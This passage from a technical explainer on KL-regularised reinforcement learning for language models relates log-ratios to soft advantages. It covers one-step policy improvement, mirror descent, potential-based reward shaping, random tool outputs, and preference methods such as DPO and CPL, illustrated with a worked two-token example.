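| Ordinary, old policy | The old policy, here the reference | Ignored | 0 | 0 |
| Soft, current policy | The current policy, here the optimal one | Counted for this action too | 0 | 0 |

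The reference policy's soft advantages are also zero for the first token, but when the first token is A, they are 1 and −1 for the second, so the reference policy is not optimal.

Subtracting β log(π/π_ref) from each token's reward and then computing an ordinary advantage gives the current policy's soft advantage. As training converges, the average advantage for each token shrinks to zero, while β times the log-ratio approaches the soft optimal advantage. The log-ratios can therefore still be informative when the advantages are near zero at the end of training.

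### One improvement step from an old policy

The old policy's advantage has a log-ratio formula of its own, which is easy to mistake for the central result. Suppose that in each state a new policy has to maximise

Σₐ π(a|s) A^old(s,a) − β KL(π‖π_old)

This is the single-decision problem again, with the old policy's advantage as the reward, so the solution is

π_new(a|s) = π_old(a|s) exp(A^old(s,a)/β) / Z(s)
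log(π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s)) = A^old(s,a)/β − log Z(s)

The calculation keeps later choices fixed at π_old, whereas the soft optimal advantage lets them improve too. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) notes that Q^old can replace A^old in the objective. The two differ by the same amount for every action in a given state, so the replacement changes only Z(s).

In *Bellman Policy Optimization*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) find the constant log Z(s) by averaging the log-ratio under π_old. The advantages average to zero, so log Z(s) = KL(π_old‖π_new). The old policy's advantage is therefore β times the sum of the log-ratio and this KL divergence.

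In the example, when the first token is A, the reference policy's advantages for the second token are 1 for A and −1 for B. At β = 1, log Z(s) is 0.434, so the log-ratios are 0.566 and −1.434. These equal the soft optimal advantages for the second token, because it is the last token and there are no later choices to improve.

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the formula in reverse. A language model comments on a finished attempt, and the agent's model then recomputes its action probabilities with the comment in its prompt. The method treats the change in log-probabilities as the original policy's advantage. In a one-dimensional world where the agent had to fetch a key and then unlock a door, this took about a hundredth as many samples as averaging returns.

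In the paper's theorem, the log-ratio is proportional to the original policy's advantage. This can't be literally true when the two policies differ, because under the original policy the advantage averages to zero, while the log-ratio averages to minus a KL divergence, which is negative. The formula used for estimation adds log Z(s), which restores the missing constant.

### Why the first token stays at 50/50

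At the start of the example, both actions have zero advantage under the reference policy, so one improvement step leaves the first token at 50/50. But the full solution chooses A with probability 0.607.

In the improvement step, the value of a first A is calculated from what the reference would do next, which is to complete AB half the time. In the full solution, the optimal policy chooses the second token, so the soft value is 1.434 after a first A and 1 after a first B. The soft value is therefore higher in a state where the policy can still choose a good continuation, even if the reference's average continuation is no better.

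The improvement step does correct the second token, raising the objective from 1.000 for the reference policy to 1.217 for the new one, compared with an optimum of 1.240. One step achieves 90% of the possible gain, even though it leaves the log-ratio for the first token at zero. The new policy's own soft advantages for the first token are 0.217 and −0.217, so a further step would change that token's probabilities.

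The two policies also assign different probabilities to whole responses. The one-step policy produces AA with probability 0.440, and the optimal policy with probability 0.534. Zhang shows that the two agree only if the sum of log Z(s) is the same along every response. In the example, the sum is 0.434 for responses that start with A and zero for those that start with B.

The difference depends on β. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that the soft value approaches the reference policy's average reward when β is large and the highest available reward when β is small. After a first token of A, these limits are 1 and 2. When β is large, the full solution also leaves the first token's probabilities close to 50/50.

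*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two approaches choose opposite branches. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. In the right branch, the reference policy earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. As β goes to zero, the one-step policy always goes left and earns 0.1, while the full solution goes right and earns 1.

Suppose the reference picks either branch equally often and β = 0.1. The right branch then has a soft value of 0.70, and the full solution chooses it more than 99% of the time. The one-step policy goes left 62% of the time. Above a β of about 0.73, the full solution also chooses left more often, because the KL penalty for moving the policy towards the rare reward is too large.

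*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses the one-step formula to steer a frozen model, valuing each partial text by the expected reward when the base model finishes it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues propose Q♯, an algorithm that estimates the soft action value instead, and compare the two methods on mathematics problems.

| Test and base model | Accuracy: base, one-step, Q♯ | KL from base: one-step, Q♯ |
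|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1%, 77.8%, 78.4% | 6.39, 2.65 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9%, 45.3%, 46.7% | 26.8, 8.69 |

Q♯ stayed much closer to the base model, but the differences in accuracy are small and may have another cause, since Q♯ also collects new data as it learns and predicts the distribution of rewards instead of their mean. Replacing its training loss with a squared error lowered validation accuracy by 0.9 points on the first combination and 2.0 on the second, more than its lead over the one-step method.

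### From REPS to policy mirror descent

The improvement step predates its use in language models. Zhang traces it to relative entropy policy search (REPS), which Jan Peters, Katharina Mülling and Yasemin Altün published in 2010. Relative entropy is another name for KL divergence.

Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), from Abbas Abdolmaleki and colleagues in 2018, repeatedly estimates the current policy's action values, computes the improved policy, and moves the neural network towards it. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), from Xue Bin Peng and colleagues in 2019, fits the same kind of target by maximum likelihood, weighting each recorded action by exp(A^old/β). After a first A in the example, these weights are 2.72 for a second A and 0.37 for a second B. The reference chooses both equally often, so the fitted policy chooses a second A with probability 0.881, which matches the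 formula.

*Local Search for Policy Iteration in Continuous Control* (Springenberg, Heess and colleagues, 2020) calls MPO's target "one-step improved" and extends it to K steps. The K-step policy acts optimally under the KL-regularised objective for K steps and then returns to the old policy. K = 1 gives MPO's target, and in the two-token example K = 2 gives the full solution.

Looking further ahead generally requires a model of the environment. On simulated control tasks, a method that searched 10 steps ahead learned only slightly faster than a version of MPO with extra updates, and all the methods reached similar final performance. Repeating a one-step improvement can therefore make up for much of what a single step misses.

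Policy mirror descent, which Guanghui Lan analysed in a 2023 paper, repeats this update, using each new policy as the old policy for the next step. Mirror descent generalises gradient descent to other ways of measuring distance, here KL divergence. In the example, with β = 1, the probability of a first A is 0.5 after one step, 0.682 after two and 0.849 after three. The second step favours A because by then the policy has learned to follow it with another A.

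The sequence passes 0.607 and approaches a policy that always writes AA, the best policy with no KL penalty. Each penalty applies only to the distance from the previous policy, so it limits how fast the policy changes but does not keep it near the original model. To solve the KL-regularised objective, each step must instead tilt the original reference by the current policy's soft action values. In the example, this version reaches 0.607 after two steps and stays there.

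*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) bounds the speed of exact mirror descent when the whole response is a single decision. After t steps, the expected reward for a prompt is within (β/t) log(1/p) of the highest reward, where p is the original model's probability of giving a best response. If p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the gap after ten steps is at most 0.069.

With repeated steps, the log-ratio between the trained policy and the original model becomes the sum of the advantages of all the intermediate policies, divided by β, minus a constant for each state. After three steps in the example, the first-token log-ratios are 0.529 and −1.196, compared with soft optimal advantages of 0.194 and −0.240. To the extent that training without a fixed reference resembles mirror descent, its log-ratios combine the advantages of earlier policies.

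Song and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter language model on mathematics using a method based on the mirror-descent step. Their method reached a peak average accuracy of 50.5% on the AIME competition problems from 2024 to 2026, 3.1 to 11.0 points higher than four other methods. This is only indirect evidence for the step, because the practical algorithm approximates it in several ways.

*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) combines the one-step formula with a different advantage. By default, this is the log-ratio between a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and that model's reference. If DPO has reached its optimum, the log-ratio represents a soft optimal advantage rather than the old policy's advantage. When β = 1 and the old policy is the DPO model's reference, the target is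 the DPO model. A smaller β moves the target further from the reference. If the DPO model were the optimal policy in the two-token example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 would raise the target's probability of a first A from 0.607 to 0.704.

### GRPO's advantage and PPO's ratio

GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores response i by its normalised reward:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

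Every token in the response gets this score. In a group that contains AA, AB, BA and BB once each, the mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.707, so the scores are 1.414, −1.414, 0 and 0. The first A gets 1.414 in AA and −1.414 in AB, although it is the same action in the same state. Its average score is zero, which matches the reference policy's ordinary advantage. For the first token, the GRPO score is therefore a noisy, rescaled estimate of the old policy's advantage.

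Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 would leave GRPO's scores unchanged but would change the soft optimal advantages and the optimal policy. The rescaling also differs between prompts. With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct response gets a score of 3 if a tenth of the group is correct and 1 if half is. Without the division, these scores would be 0.9 and 0.5.

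PPO multiplies its advantage estimates by a ratio of probabilities, ρ = π_θ(a|s)/π_old(a|s), where π_old generated the current batch. The ratio corrects for the changes that π_θ undergoes while the program reuses the batch. For each action, PPO maximises

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Â)

where the clip function replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage earns nothing more once ρ exceeds 1.2. Lowering the probability of an action with a negative advantage earns nothing more once ρ falls below 0.8.

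The ratio does not measure how good an action is, because at the start of each batch π_θ equals π_old and every action has a ratio of 1, apart from numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. Brown and colleagues write separate KL penalties for the two comparisons, one towards the previous policy and the other towards the fixed reference.

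Over a long training run, the two ratios can be very different. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.5% and training multiplies that probability by 1.05 in each of 100 rounds. PPO's ratio never exceeds 1.05, but the token ends with a probability of 66%. That is about 131 times its probability under the original model, a log-ratio of 4.88.

### The soft value is lower than the average of Q*

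Oh and colleagues leave the KL term out of their definition of V*, and they also describe the soft optimal advantage as a comparison with "the average action under the optimal policy". *PITA* (2025) includes the term and gives the soft value as the average of Q* under the optimal policy minus the KL penalty.

Subtracting only the average of Q* would score the two possible first tokens 0.171 and −0.263 instead of 0.194 and −0.240. The order of tokens within a state would stay the same, because each score is lower by the same amount, the omitted penalty. But this penalty varies between states. It is 0.023 at the start and 0.328 after a first A, so a second A would score 0.238 instead of 0.566, and the total for AA would fall from 0.760 to 0.409. The scores in Oh and colleagues' experiments don't have this error, because they are computed directly from the log-ratio.

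## From advantage to reward, and what random environments change

An advantage compares actions within one state, so it does not directly give the reward the policy was trained on. If transitions are deterministic, the optimal policy's log-ratios determine the total reward of every response to a prompt, up to a constant. If transitions are random, the log-ratios no longer determine the total reward in this way, even though each action's log-ratio still gives its soft optimal advantage.

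### How the values cancel

In a deterministic process, action a in state s leads to a single next state s′, so Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V*(s′). Subtracting V*(s) gives

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

A token's log-ratio therefore combines its reward with the change in soft value it causes. In the two-token example, with β = 1, choosing A as the first token gives no reward but raises the soft value from 1.240 to 1.434, so the log-ratio is 0.194. Choosing A again gives a reward of 2 and ends the response, where the soft value is zero, so the log-ratio is 2 − 1.434 = 0.566.

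When these terms are added up over a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the starting value is left:

Σₜ β log(π*(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)) = R − V*(s₀)

Here R is the total reward. For AA, the sum is 0.194 + 0.566 = 0.760, which is the total reward of 2 minus the starting value of 1.240. For AB the sum is 0.194 − 1.434 = −1.240, and for BA and BB it is −0.240. Rafailov and colleagues use this cancellation to reconcile the token-by-token description of text generation with one that treats a response as a single action. Oh and colleagues write that the value terms vanish when transitions are deterministic, but the starting value remains.

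The starting value cancels when we compare responses to the same prompt, as preference training does, but it matters when the prompts differ. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference policy is right 90% of the time on one question and 1% of the time on another. At β = 1 the starting values are 0.935 and 0.017, so a correct answer scores 1 − 0.935 = 0.065 on the easy question and 1 − 0.017 = 0.983 on the hard one. The sign of the score still separates correct answers from wrong ones when rewards are right-or-wrong, but with graded rewards a mediocre answer to a hard prompt can score higher than an excellent answer to an easy one.

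If the only reward comes at the end, the soft value at any point in a response is V*(s₀) plus the sum of the log-ratios up to that point. The training method *VIMPO* (2026) builds a similar running value from a policy's accumulated log-ratios and an estimate of the starting value, with a correction for KL terms. No reward remains after the last token, so the method trains the policy to bring this value to zero at the end of every response.

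### Potential-based shaping

The same cancellation appears in an older result about giving a learner hints. A designer may want to add a bonus for progress, because the real reward comes late. But if an agent earns a bonus for each step towards a goal and loses nothing for stepping away, it can earn more by going back and forth than by arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that are not differences of a potential. A potential Φ is any function of the state, and the safe bonus is its discounted change:

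r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, moving to a state with a higher potential adds a bonus to the reward, and moving back subtracts the same amount. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still give positive bonuses. But an agent can't gain from looping, because the discounted bonuses add up to the same amount under every policy.

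*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the return of a trajectory with T steps after shaping as

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The policy does not affect the starting state, but it may affect where the trajectory ends. The potential must therefore be zero in every terminal state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. In the two-token example, a potential of 2 at the end of AB would make AB worth as much as AA.

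Under that condition, shaping shifts the value of every policy by −Φ(s₀). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies. KL penalties do not depend on the reward, so the ranking is also preserved under the KL-regularised objective.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the process, no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant also preserves the optimal policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, but under KL regularisation it amounts to changing β.

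*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves for the entropy-regularised case that shaping lowers every soft action value in a state by Φ(s). The same holds with a KL penalty. The state's soft value falls by the same amount, so neither the advantage nor the log-ratio changes. Rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same optimal policy. Choosing V* as the potential gives one such reward, which equals β times the log-ratio.

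The table shows three members for the two-token example. The middle column uses a potential of 1 after either first token and zero elsewhere. The value 1 is the reference policy's average reward from that point.

| Token | Original reward | Shaped by the reference's average | Shaped by V* (the log-ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0 | 1 | 0.194 |
| First B | 0 | 1 | −0.240 |
| A after A | 2 | 1 | 0.566 |
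| B after A | 0 | −1 | −1.434 |
| A or B after B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three rewards lead to the same optimal policy, but some may be easier to learn from than others. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the choice of potential affects how quickly an agent learns. In the last column, each token's reward already includes that token's effect on the future, so the agent can learn the right probabilities in each state without looking ahead. Rafailov and colleagues credit the first derivation of this reward, in 2023, to Joe Watson, Sandy Huang and Nicolas Heess, who called it "coherent".

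We cannot tell from the two policies alone which column was used in training, but other information can narrow the choice. If the reward came only at the end, the log-ratios determine the reward of every response up to one unknown constant per prompt. If we also know that AB earned zero, its summed log-ratio of −1.240 gives us that constant, and we can then calculate all the other rewards.

### Rewards, action values and logits

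Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards and optimal soft action values correspond one to one in the token-level process. Given a reward for every token in every state, one can work backwards from the end of each text and calculate a unique Q*. Conversely, given Q*, one can calculate V* in each state and subtract the next state's value to get the reward:

r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s′)

Their proof that different rewards give different action values also works backwards. If two rewards differ, they must differ at some token and agree on everything that can follow it. The value after that token is then the same under both rewards, so the token's action value must differ between them.

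The result treats β and the reference policy as fixed, and it sets the value at the end of a text to zero. The proof also assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the process never returns to an earlier state. Text generation meets the last condition because every token makes the text longer. Without discounting, a loop can leave action values undetermined. Suppose a state has only one action, which leads back to the same state and earns nothing. The equation for its action value is Q* = Q*, which any number satisfies. Earlier proofs avoided this with a discount factor below 1, since Q* = γQ* has only the solution zero.

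The correspondence is between rewards and action values, not between rewards and policies. A policy determines only the differences between action values in a state, as Zhang notes. For a language model, the missing information is the free constant in the logits. Adding c(s) to every logit in state s changes the calculated reward to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) − c(s′)

This is potential-based shaping with Φ = −c, so Rafailov and colleagues identify the constant with the potential.

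*LC-ERD* (2026), a method for training models to reason, treats a pretrained model's logits as soft action values and calculates a reward for each token from them. If the first token is A, adding 5 to all the logits for the token after it would not change the probability of any text. But it would lower the calculated reward for A by 5 and raise the reward for the next token by 5. Maximum-likelihood training does not determine such added constants, because its objective depends on the logits only through the softmax. The paper interprets the calculated reward as a measure of logical consistency, but the formula alone can't support this because it produces a reward from any set of logits. Log-ratios don't depend on the added constants because they use normalised probabilities.

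### When a coin chooses the second token

Now suppose the policy chooses only the first token, and a fair coin chooses the second. The rewards are still 2 for AA, 0 for AB and 1 for BA or BB. The reference policy already chose the second token with equal probability, so the distribution of its outputs is unchanged.

The optimal policy, however, changes, because it can no longer choose to follow a first A with another A. The soft value after a first A therefore falls from 1.434 to 1, the average of 2 and 0. The soft value after a first B is also 1. Both first tokens are equally good, so the optimal policy returns to 50/50 and every log-ratio is zero.

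These zeros are the correct advantages. With random transitions,

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + E[V*(s′)] − V*(s)

and the coin affects only the expectation. But the sum over a response no longer gives its reward, since AA earns 2 and AB earns 0 with the same summed log-ratio. The missing part is the luck of each transition, V*(s′) − E[V*(s′)], meaning how much better the new state is than the average one that could have followed. Including it gives

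R = V*(s₀) + Σ β log-ratio + Σ luck

If the reward comes after the coin lands, this is 2 = 1 + 0 + 1 for AA, 0 = 1 + 0 − 1 for AB, and 1 = 1 + 0 + 0 for both BA and BB.

The cancellation fails for individual attempts, but luck averages to zero whichever policy chooses the actions. Over many attempts at the same prompt, β times the average of the summed log-ratios therefore still equals the average reward minus V*(s₀).

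No other calculation from the two policies could recover the coin's rewards, because the optimal policy would be 50/50 whether AA and AB both earned 1 or earned 1,001 and −999. Someone who also knew the transition probabilities could use r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − E[V*(s′)], but would still need the absolute action values. Even these would give only the average reward when an action's reward depends on chance.

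### Reweighting lucky trajectories

The formula for a single decision multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(R/β). Applied to whole trajectories in the coin example, it gives AA a probability of 0.534 and a first A a probability of 0.607. These are the same numbers as when the policy chose both tokens, because the calculation treats the coin's outcome as if the policy had chosen it. To produce this distribution, the coin would have to land on A 88% of the time after a first A.

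A policy that chose A with probability 0.607 would still earn an average of 1, because the coin stays fair. But it would have a KL penalty of 0.023, so its objective would be 0.977, compared with 1 for the 50/50 policy.

Levine shows that reweighting trajectories replaces the average over next states with an optimistic one. With β written out, the action value becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log E[exp(V(s′)/β)]

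A small chance of a very good outcome can dominate this expression, however bad the other outcomes are. Suppose the coin is biased, so that choosing A first gives a reward of 2 only 30% of the time and 0 otherwise. A's average reward is then 0.6, less than the certain 1 from B. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy chooses A 1.8% of the time, but reweighting whole trajectories gives A a probability of more than 99.9%.

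A training program could make this mistake by sampling trajectories, weighting each by exp(R/β) and fitting the policy to the result. Many of the highly weighted trajectories would be lucky gambles, so the policy would learn to gamble. Levine keeps the transition probabilities fixed while fitting the policy, which restores the ordinary average. Causal entropy also prevents this mistake, because it conditions each action only on what has already happened.

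### Agents that use tools

For an agent, the coin stands for the unpredictable tool outputs and user replies that follow each message. Oh and colleagues show that this randomness stops the value terms from cancelling, so the log-ratios do not recover the reward. They propose using the advantage instead.

They argue that an advantage is in any case a better measure of an action, since a reward mixes the action's quality with the difficulty of the situation. The coin example supports this, because choosing A was equally good whether it led to 2 or to 0. But leaving out the situation also limits how well log-ratios can predict whether an attempt succeeds. Suppose a search returns useless pages and the agent's soft value falls from 0.7 to 0.2, when the average result would have left it at 0.7. No token's log-ratio includes this loss. The later log-ratios only measure how well the agent chooses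 from its worse position. Oh and colleagues also use combined scores to predict whether whole attempts succeed, but even an exactly optimal policy's summed log-ratios would leave out this kind of luck.

Within a single message, transitions are deterministic, so the values still cancel. Summing the log-ratios of its tokens and multiplying by β gives

rewards during the message + E[V* after the reply] − V* before the message

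This is the soft optimal advantage of the whole message, treated as one action. Randomness in the environment therefore doesn't prevent us from scoring an agent one message at a time. It causes difficulty when we add up the message scores and interpret the total as the reward of the attempt.

Zhang gives an even simpler counterexample to reweighting. An agent has only one possible action, which gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so every policy has a value of 0.5. At β = 1, reweighting whole trajectories gives a value of 0.620 and raises the probability of a reward of 1 to 73%.

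The probabilities of tool outputs cancel when one divides a trajectory's probability under one policy by its probability under another, so a developer can calculate the log-ratio of a whole trajectory from the agent's tokens alone. But Zhang warns that the reweighted distribution may still be unachievable, because it may require tool outputs to occur with different probabilities. Zhang instead sets a target for the policy in each state and leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged.

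The cancellation is exact only if each tool output is a function of the history before it, as a calculator's is. Otherwise, the error in the recovered reward is the total luck, so its size depends on the task. An unpredictable timestamp in a tool's output, for example, adds no error if it doesn't affect how well the agent can do from there.

### Discounting and partial responses

With a discount factor below 1, the log-ratio formula multiplies the next state's value by γ. The values then cancel only if the sum weights the log-ratio at step t by γᵗ, counting steps from zero. In the original two-token example with γ = 0.9, the starting value is 1.114. The weighted sum for AA is 0.176 + 0.9 × 0.566 = 0.686, which equals the discounted reward of 1.8 minus the starting value.

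An unweighted sum of the log-ratios falls short of R − V*(s₀) by the sum of (1 − γ)V* over the intermediate states. Levine's interpretation of discounting, in which the process ends with probability 1 − γ after each action, explains the gap. Surviving an action is then luck that raises the expected value from γV* to V*, a gain of (1 − γ)V*.

For part of a response, without discounting and with deterministic transitions, β times the summed log-ratio equals the reward within the segment plus the value of its final state minus the value of its first state. In the two-token example, the first tokens A and B both receive no reward, but their scores differ by 0.434 because they lead to states with different values.

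This is useful for search, because a planner that looks only a few tokens ahead would otherwise have to estimate the value of the last state separately. Rafailov and colleagues consider a search for the best next K tokens, where the score is the reward, plus β times the log-probability under the reference policy, plus the optimal value of the resulting state. Apart from a constant, this score is β times the log-probability of those tokens under the optimal policy, so the highest-scoring tokens are the optimal policy's most probable K-token continuation.

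## Learning from preferences through the log-ratio

When transitions are deterministic, the optimal policy's log-ratios give the reward of each response up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes the constant. A training program can therefore adjust a policy until its log-ratios fit people's choices between responses, without a separate reward model.

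### From scores to choices

This requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference matters. The model also fixes the unit of reward, since a lead of 1 always means odds of e to 1.

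In ordinary RLHF, a developer first fits the reward model by choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, and then runs KL-regularised reinforcement learning with the model's scores as the reward.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the two stages. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an introductory book on RLHF, gives the full derivation. It starts from the formula for a single decision, rearranged to give the reward:

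r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs the difference between two rewards. Both contain the same β log Z(x), because both responses answer the same prompt, so the term cancels:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ( β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) )

The cancellation makes the method practical, because the remaining expression contains only four probabilities, which the two models can compute directly. DPO puts the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π* and maximises the probability of the recorded choices. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

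L = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)) )

Suppose β = 0.1. The chosen response has a log-probability of −45 under the reference and −42 under the policy, so its log-ratio is 3. For the rejected response, the log-probabilities are −48 and −50, so its log-ratio is −2. The margin inside the logistic function is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. The policy gives the judge's choice a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and the loss is log 2 = 0.693.

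Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. This widens the margin, but both responses can still become less probable. The size of the step is proportional to the probability that the policy gives to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.378 in the example, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. It is 0.622 for a pair with a margin of −0.5, which the policy ranks in the wrong order.

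With unlimited comparisons of every pair, the loss is lowest when β times the difference in log-ratios equals the difference in rewards. In the two-token example, where AA earns 2, AB earns 0 and β = 1, the optimal policy's log-ratios are 0.760 and −1.240, which also differ by 2. So if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, DPO has the same optimum as KL-regularised reinforcement learning with a perfect reward model.

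According to Lambert, developers took some months to discover that DPO needs unusually low learning rates. Zephyr, a chat model released in October 2023, was DPO's first popular success, and Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 later used DPO or a variant of it. DPO needs less computing power than reinforcement learning and is easier to program, which allowed many more people to experiment with preference training.

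### What the token-level derivation adds

The 2023 derivation treats a whole response as a single action. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues repeated it with each token as an action. They applied the Bradley–Terry model to the sum of the token rewards. The intermediate values cancel in this sum, which leaves the starting value V*(s₀) plus β times the summed log-ratios. Both responses start from the same prompt, so V*(s₀) cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so the loss is identical to the one above.

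Under the new derivation, each token's log-ratio is the soft optimal advantage for some token-level reward, rather than an arbitrary share of the response's score. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio doesn't limit which preferences DPO can fit. For any token-level reward, some policy's log-ratios imply the same preferences between complete responses and the same optimal policy.

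In principle, judges never have to compare single tokens. In the two-token example, perfect data on whole responses would give AA a probability of 0.534 and AB a probability of 0.072, so the probability of a first A would be their sum, 0.606. But this calculation uses every response that begins with A, and no dataset of real text contains every continuation of a token.

The derivation also requires deterministic transitions. Suppose a fair coin picks the second token, as in the earlier example. AA and AB then have the same summed log-ratio, so the DPO formula predicts that a judge will prefer AA half the time. A judge who compares rewards would prefer AA 88% of the time. The same problem arises when an agent's tools return unpredictable results.

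### Reward or regret

Researchers who train robots often ask people to compare short clips of behaviour, called segments. Two segments may start in different states and stop before the task is over, so it is less obvious what a person would base their preference on. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two accounts of how people choose.

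The dominant account is the partial-return model, in which people compare the total reward within each segment:

P(segment 1 ≻ segment 2) = σ(Σr₁ − Σr₂)

In the regret model, which Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022, people compare how far each segment departs from the best possible behaviour. The regret of an action is V* − Q*, or minus its optimal advantage, so

P(segment 1 ≻ segment 2) = σ(ΣA*₁ − ΣA*₂)

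If transitions are deterministic, a segment's regret equals the value of its first state minus both the sum of its rewards and the value of its last state.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Two segments start five steps from the goal and last two steps. In the first, the robot moves towards the goal and ends three steps away. In the second, it moves away from the goal and ends seven steps away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the partial-return model predicts a 50% chance of either choice. The first segment's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first segment with probability σ(4), or about 98%. Knox and colleagues use a similar pair, also with regrets of 0 and 4, and expect their readers to prefer the segment with no regret.

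The two models agree when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions, so DPO is compatible with either model.

Knox and colleagues cite their 2022 results as evidence for the regret model. It gave a set of real human preferences a higher likelihood than the partial-return model did, and learning with it required fewer comparisons. They add that the regret model doesn't describe human preferences universally, but they think people are nearly always influenced to some degree by where a segment starts, where it ends and whether the agent was lucky, all of which the partial-return model ignores.

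### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna and colleagues turned the regret model into a training method, contrastive preference learning (CPL), in 2023. Learning the advantages directly is difficult, because exp(A*/β) must add up to 1 over the actions in every state. A policy's probabilities meet this condition automatically. Under an entropy bonus the soft optimal advantage is β log π*, and substituting this into the regret model gives the loss

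L = −log σ( Σ γᵗ β log π_θ(a⁺|s⁺) − Σ γᵗ β log π_θ(a⁻|s⁻) )

The plus signs mark the preferred segment and the minus signs the other one. The advantage enters this formula directly, so no state values have to cancel, and the segments can start in different states and transitions can be random. The substitution changes the regret model slightly, since Knox and colleagues use the ordinary optimal advantage, while the soft version also includes future entropy. The two agree only as β approaches zero.

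Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons by judges who follow the soft regret model. In the simplest case, where each segment is one action, matching the judges' choice probabilities fixes every advantage up to one constant, c, shared by all states and actions. The values of exp(A/β) in each state must add up to 1, but a shift of c would make them add up to exp(c/β), so c must be zero.

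With a KL penalty, the log-ratio replaces the log-probability. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both start in the same state.

They tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as opening a drawer. They collected data from policies that succeeded about half the time and cut it into segments of 64 steps. They then labelled preferences between segments using regret estimates from a fully successful SAC policy. The dense datasets had a label for every pair among 2,500 segments, while the sparse datasets had only 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 segments. The main baseline, P-IQL, fits a reward model and then runs offline reinforcement learning. The table gives the success rate in per cent, averaged over the six tasks.

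| Input and comparisons | Imitating preferred segments | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot state, dense | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| Images, dense | 53.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| Robot state, sparse | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Images, sparse | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

CPL's lead was large with dense comparisons of robot states and almost vanished with sparse comparisons of images. On images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used less than a quarter as many parameters. The labels in these experiments, however, followed the regret model that CPL assumes. On other control tasks, with preferences from real people, CPL's results were mixed.

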